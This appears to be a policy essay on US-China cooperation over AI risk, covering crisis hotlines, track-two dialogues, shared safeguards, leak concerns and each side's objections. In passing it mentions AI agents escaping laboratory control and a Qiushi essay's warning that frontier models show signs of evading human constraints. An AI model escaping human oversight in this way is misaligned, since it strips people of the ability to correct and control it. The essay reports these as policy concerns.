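The comparison with the Cold War "red telephone" makes US-China hotlines sound more successful than they have been. Washington and Moscow set up their line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft near the fighting were on their way to help a damaged American ship. An AI incident channel would serve a very similar purpose, letting one side explain an alarming event before the other guesses at its meaning.

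American calls to China have often gone unanswered. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. China had also cut off several military dialogues in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two sides restored them only after a summit more than a year later.

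There are two common explanations for China's reluctance to use crisis lines. Chinese officers may lack the authority to say anything until the Party's leaders have decided on a position, which takes time. Beijing also tends to see crisis lines as a reward for good behaviour, and worries that they make it safer for American forces to operate near its coast. That worry might apply less to an AI channel, which would deal with laboratories losing control of AI agents rather than with military patrols. The delay would still be a problem, because an AI incident could be over within hours.

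*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking. That is a sensible response to this record, because officers who exchange a test message every week, and a real one about a minor incident every few months, are more likely to answer in a crisis than officers who have never used the line. In Brookings' collection, Kyle Chan similarly suggests using the channel between emergencies for regular exchanges about new risks.

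### Unofficial dialogues and the Qiushi essay

Much of the detailed thinking comes from "track two" dialogues, in which scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. The participants in the Brookings collection belong to one such dialogue, which Brookings has run with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. Besides a hotline, Chan proposes common safety guidelines to keep models from helping with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. These would prevent attackers from seeking out the weakest safeguards, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Chan also wants the two governments to share what they know about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and patterns of behaviour.

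Qi Haotian supports these ideas but sets three conditions. Cooperation should deal with specific dangers, such as pathogen design or intrusions into hospitals, rather than political values. It should grow in small steps, perhaps starting with each country separately adopting similar safeguards. And it should not hold back economic development, in China or in poorer countries. Washington can easily accept the first two, but the third could be used to argue against almost any restriction, depending on who decides what counts as holding development back.

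Sharing data about attackers would probably be harder than Chan's proposal suggests. An American company that gave Chinese police a suspected terrorist's prompts might later receive a request about a dissident, whom the Chinese government could also call a threat to national security. Limiting the sharing to a narrow list of offences, such as attempts to make a pathogen, would reduce that danger.

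Scientists have been more explicit than governments about AI's biological risks. In April 2026, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement on biological misuse of AI. The group had declared in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Its members can't commit their governments, but their agreement is evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can discuss this danger without giving away secrets.

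In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The article warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

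The Qiushi essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders do not regard runaway AI as a purely American worry. Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, so the essay was probably not meant only to impress Americans. However, it does not set policy, and China has continued to promote powerful open-weight models.

### American objections

Some Americans think a Chinese lead in AI is a greater danger than any risk the two countries share. If China had the best models, it could find flaws in American systems before American defenders did, and it might feel freer to act against Taiwan. People who hold this view consider even a modest safety agreement a mistake if it slows American companies. ABC News reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow down for this reason.

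This is a strong argument against a one-sided slowdown but a much weaker one against the current talks, since an incident channel doesn't require anyone to train a smaller model. A lead also does little to stop terrorists, who can use any model good enough for their purpose, including an open-weight model several months behind the best. Bessent apparently sees no contradiction between the American lead and the military understanding, since he defended both in the same interview.

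The worry about leaks deserves more attention because exchanging testing methods could teach each side how to build what the tests are meant to detect. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, for example, is partly a list of the steps that matter. The exchange could also show where a rival's models are weak. American officials who already accuse Chinese developers of distillation will be reluctant to share anything more.

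Negotiators can reduce this problem by choosing what to exchange. They could describe how long a model is tested, who tests it and what result would delay a release, while keeping the test questions secret. Much information about testing is already public because American, British and Chinese institutions publish evaluations. The risk of leaks is a reason to begin with incident alerts and DNA screening, which reveal little about how anyone builds a model.

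The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and the trade relationship is fragile. The tariff truce expires in January, according to BigGo Finance, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. If either government quit the talks over tariffs, it might also stop answering AI alerts, just as China suspended military talks because of Taiwan. Moving the alert channel to technical agencies would give it some protection.

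### Chinese objections

Many Chinese commentators suspect that American safety arguments are meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Asia Times (2026) describes state media and commentators who say that Washington asked for the AI talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expect more American controls whatever China agrees to, and think these will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

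Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne. A Chinese official could fairly ask why the United States, if it is worried about shared dangers, keeps making it harder for China to build its own defensive tools.

The objection applies most strongly to Chan's common guidelines. Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, a strict rule against dangerous capabilities would in practice stop companies from releasing the parameters of their best models. That would hurt China, which leads in open-weight models, much more than the United States.

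The danger is still real. Shanghai AI Laboratory's own tests found weak safeguards on several Chinese models, and an attacker could use such a model against Chinese targets as easily as American ones. A government can believe that a rival is exploiting a risk and still have its own reasons to reduce it. The practical answer is to prefer measures that roughly preserve each country's position in the AI race, such as compulsory DNA screening and incident alerts. Limits on open-weight models would do so only if the United States offered something in return, such as access to defensive tools.

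### Cooperation between enemies

In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but thinks they are likely to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using advanced technology against one another. China and the United States are plainly using such technology against each other.

The history of smallpox suggests that this is too demanding. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated vaccine and the United States supplied money and experts for a campaign that had wiped out the disease by 1980. The two countries were enemies throughout, and the campaign worked because each step was useful without trust. Vaccinating a village made it safer whatever Moscow or Washington intended. Yet the Soviet Union was also secretly producing smallpox as a weapon. American and Chinese officials could likewise agree on DNA screening and benefit from it, but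 neither side should treat the other's agreement as evidence that it has no biological weapons programme.
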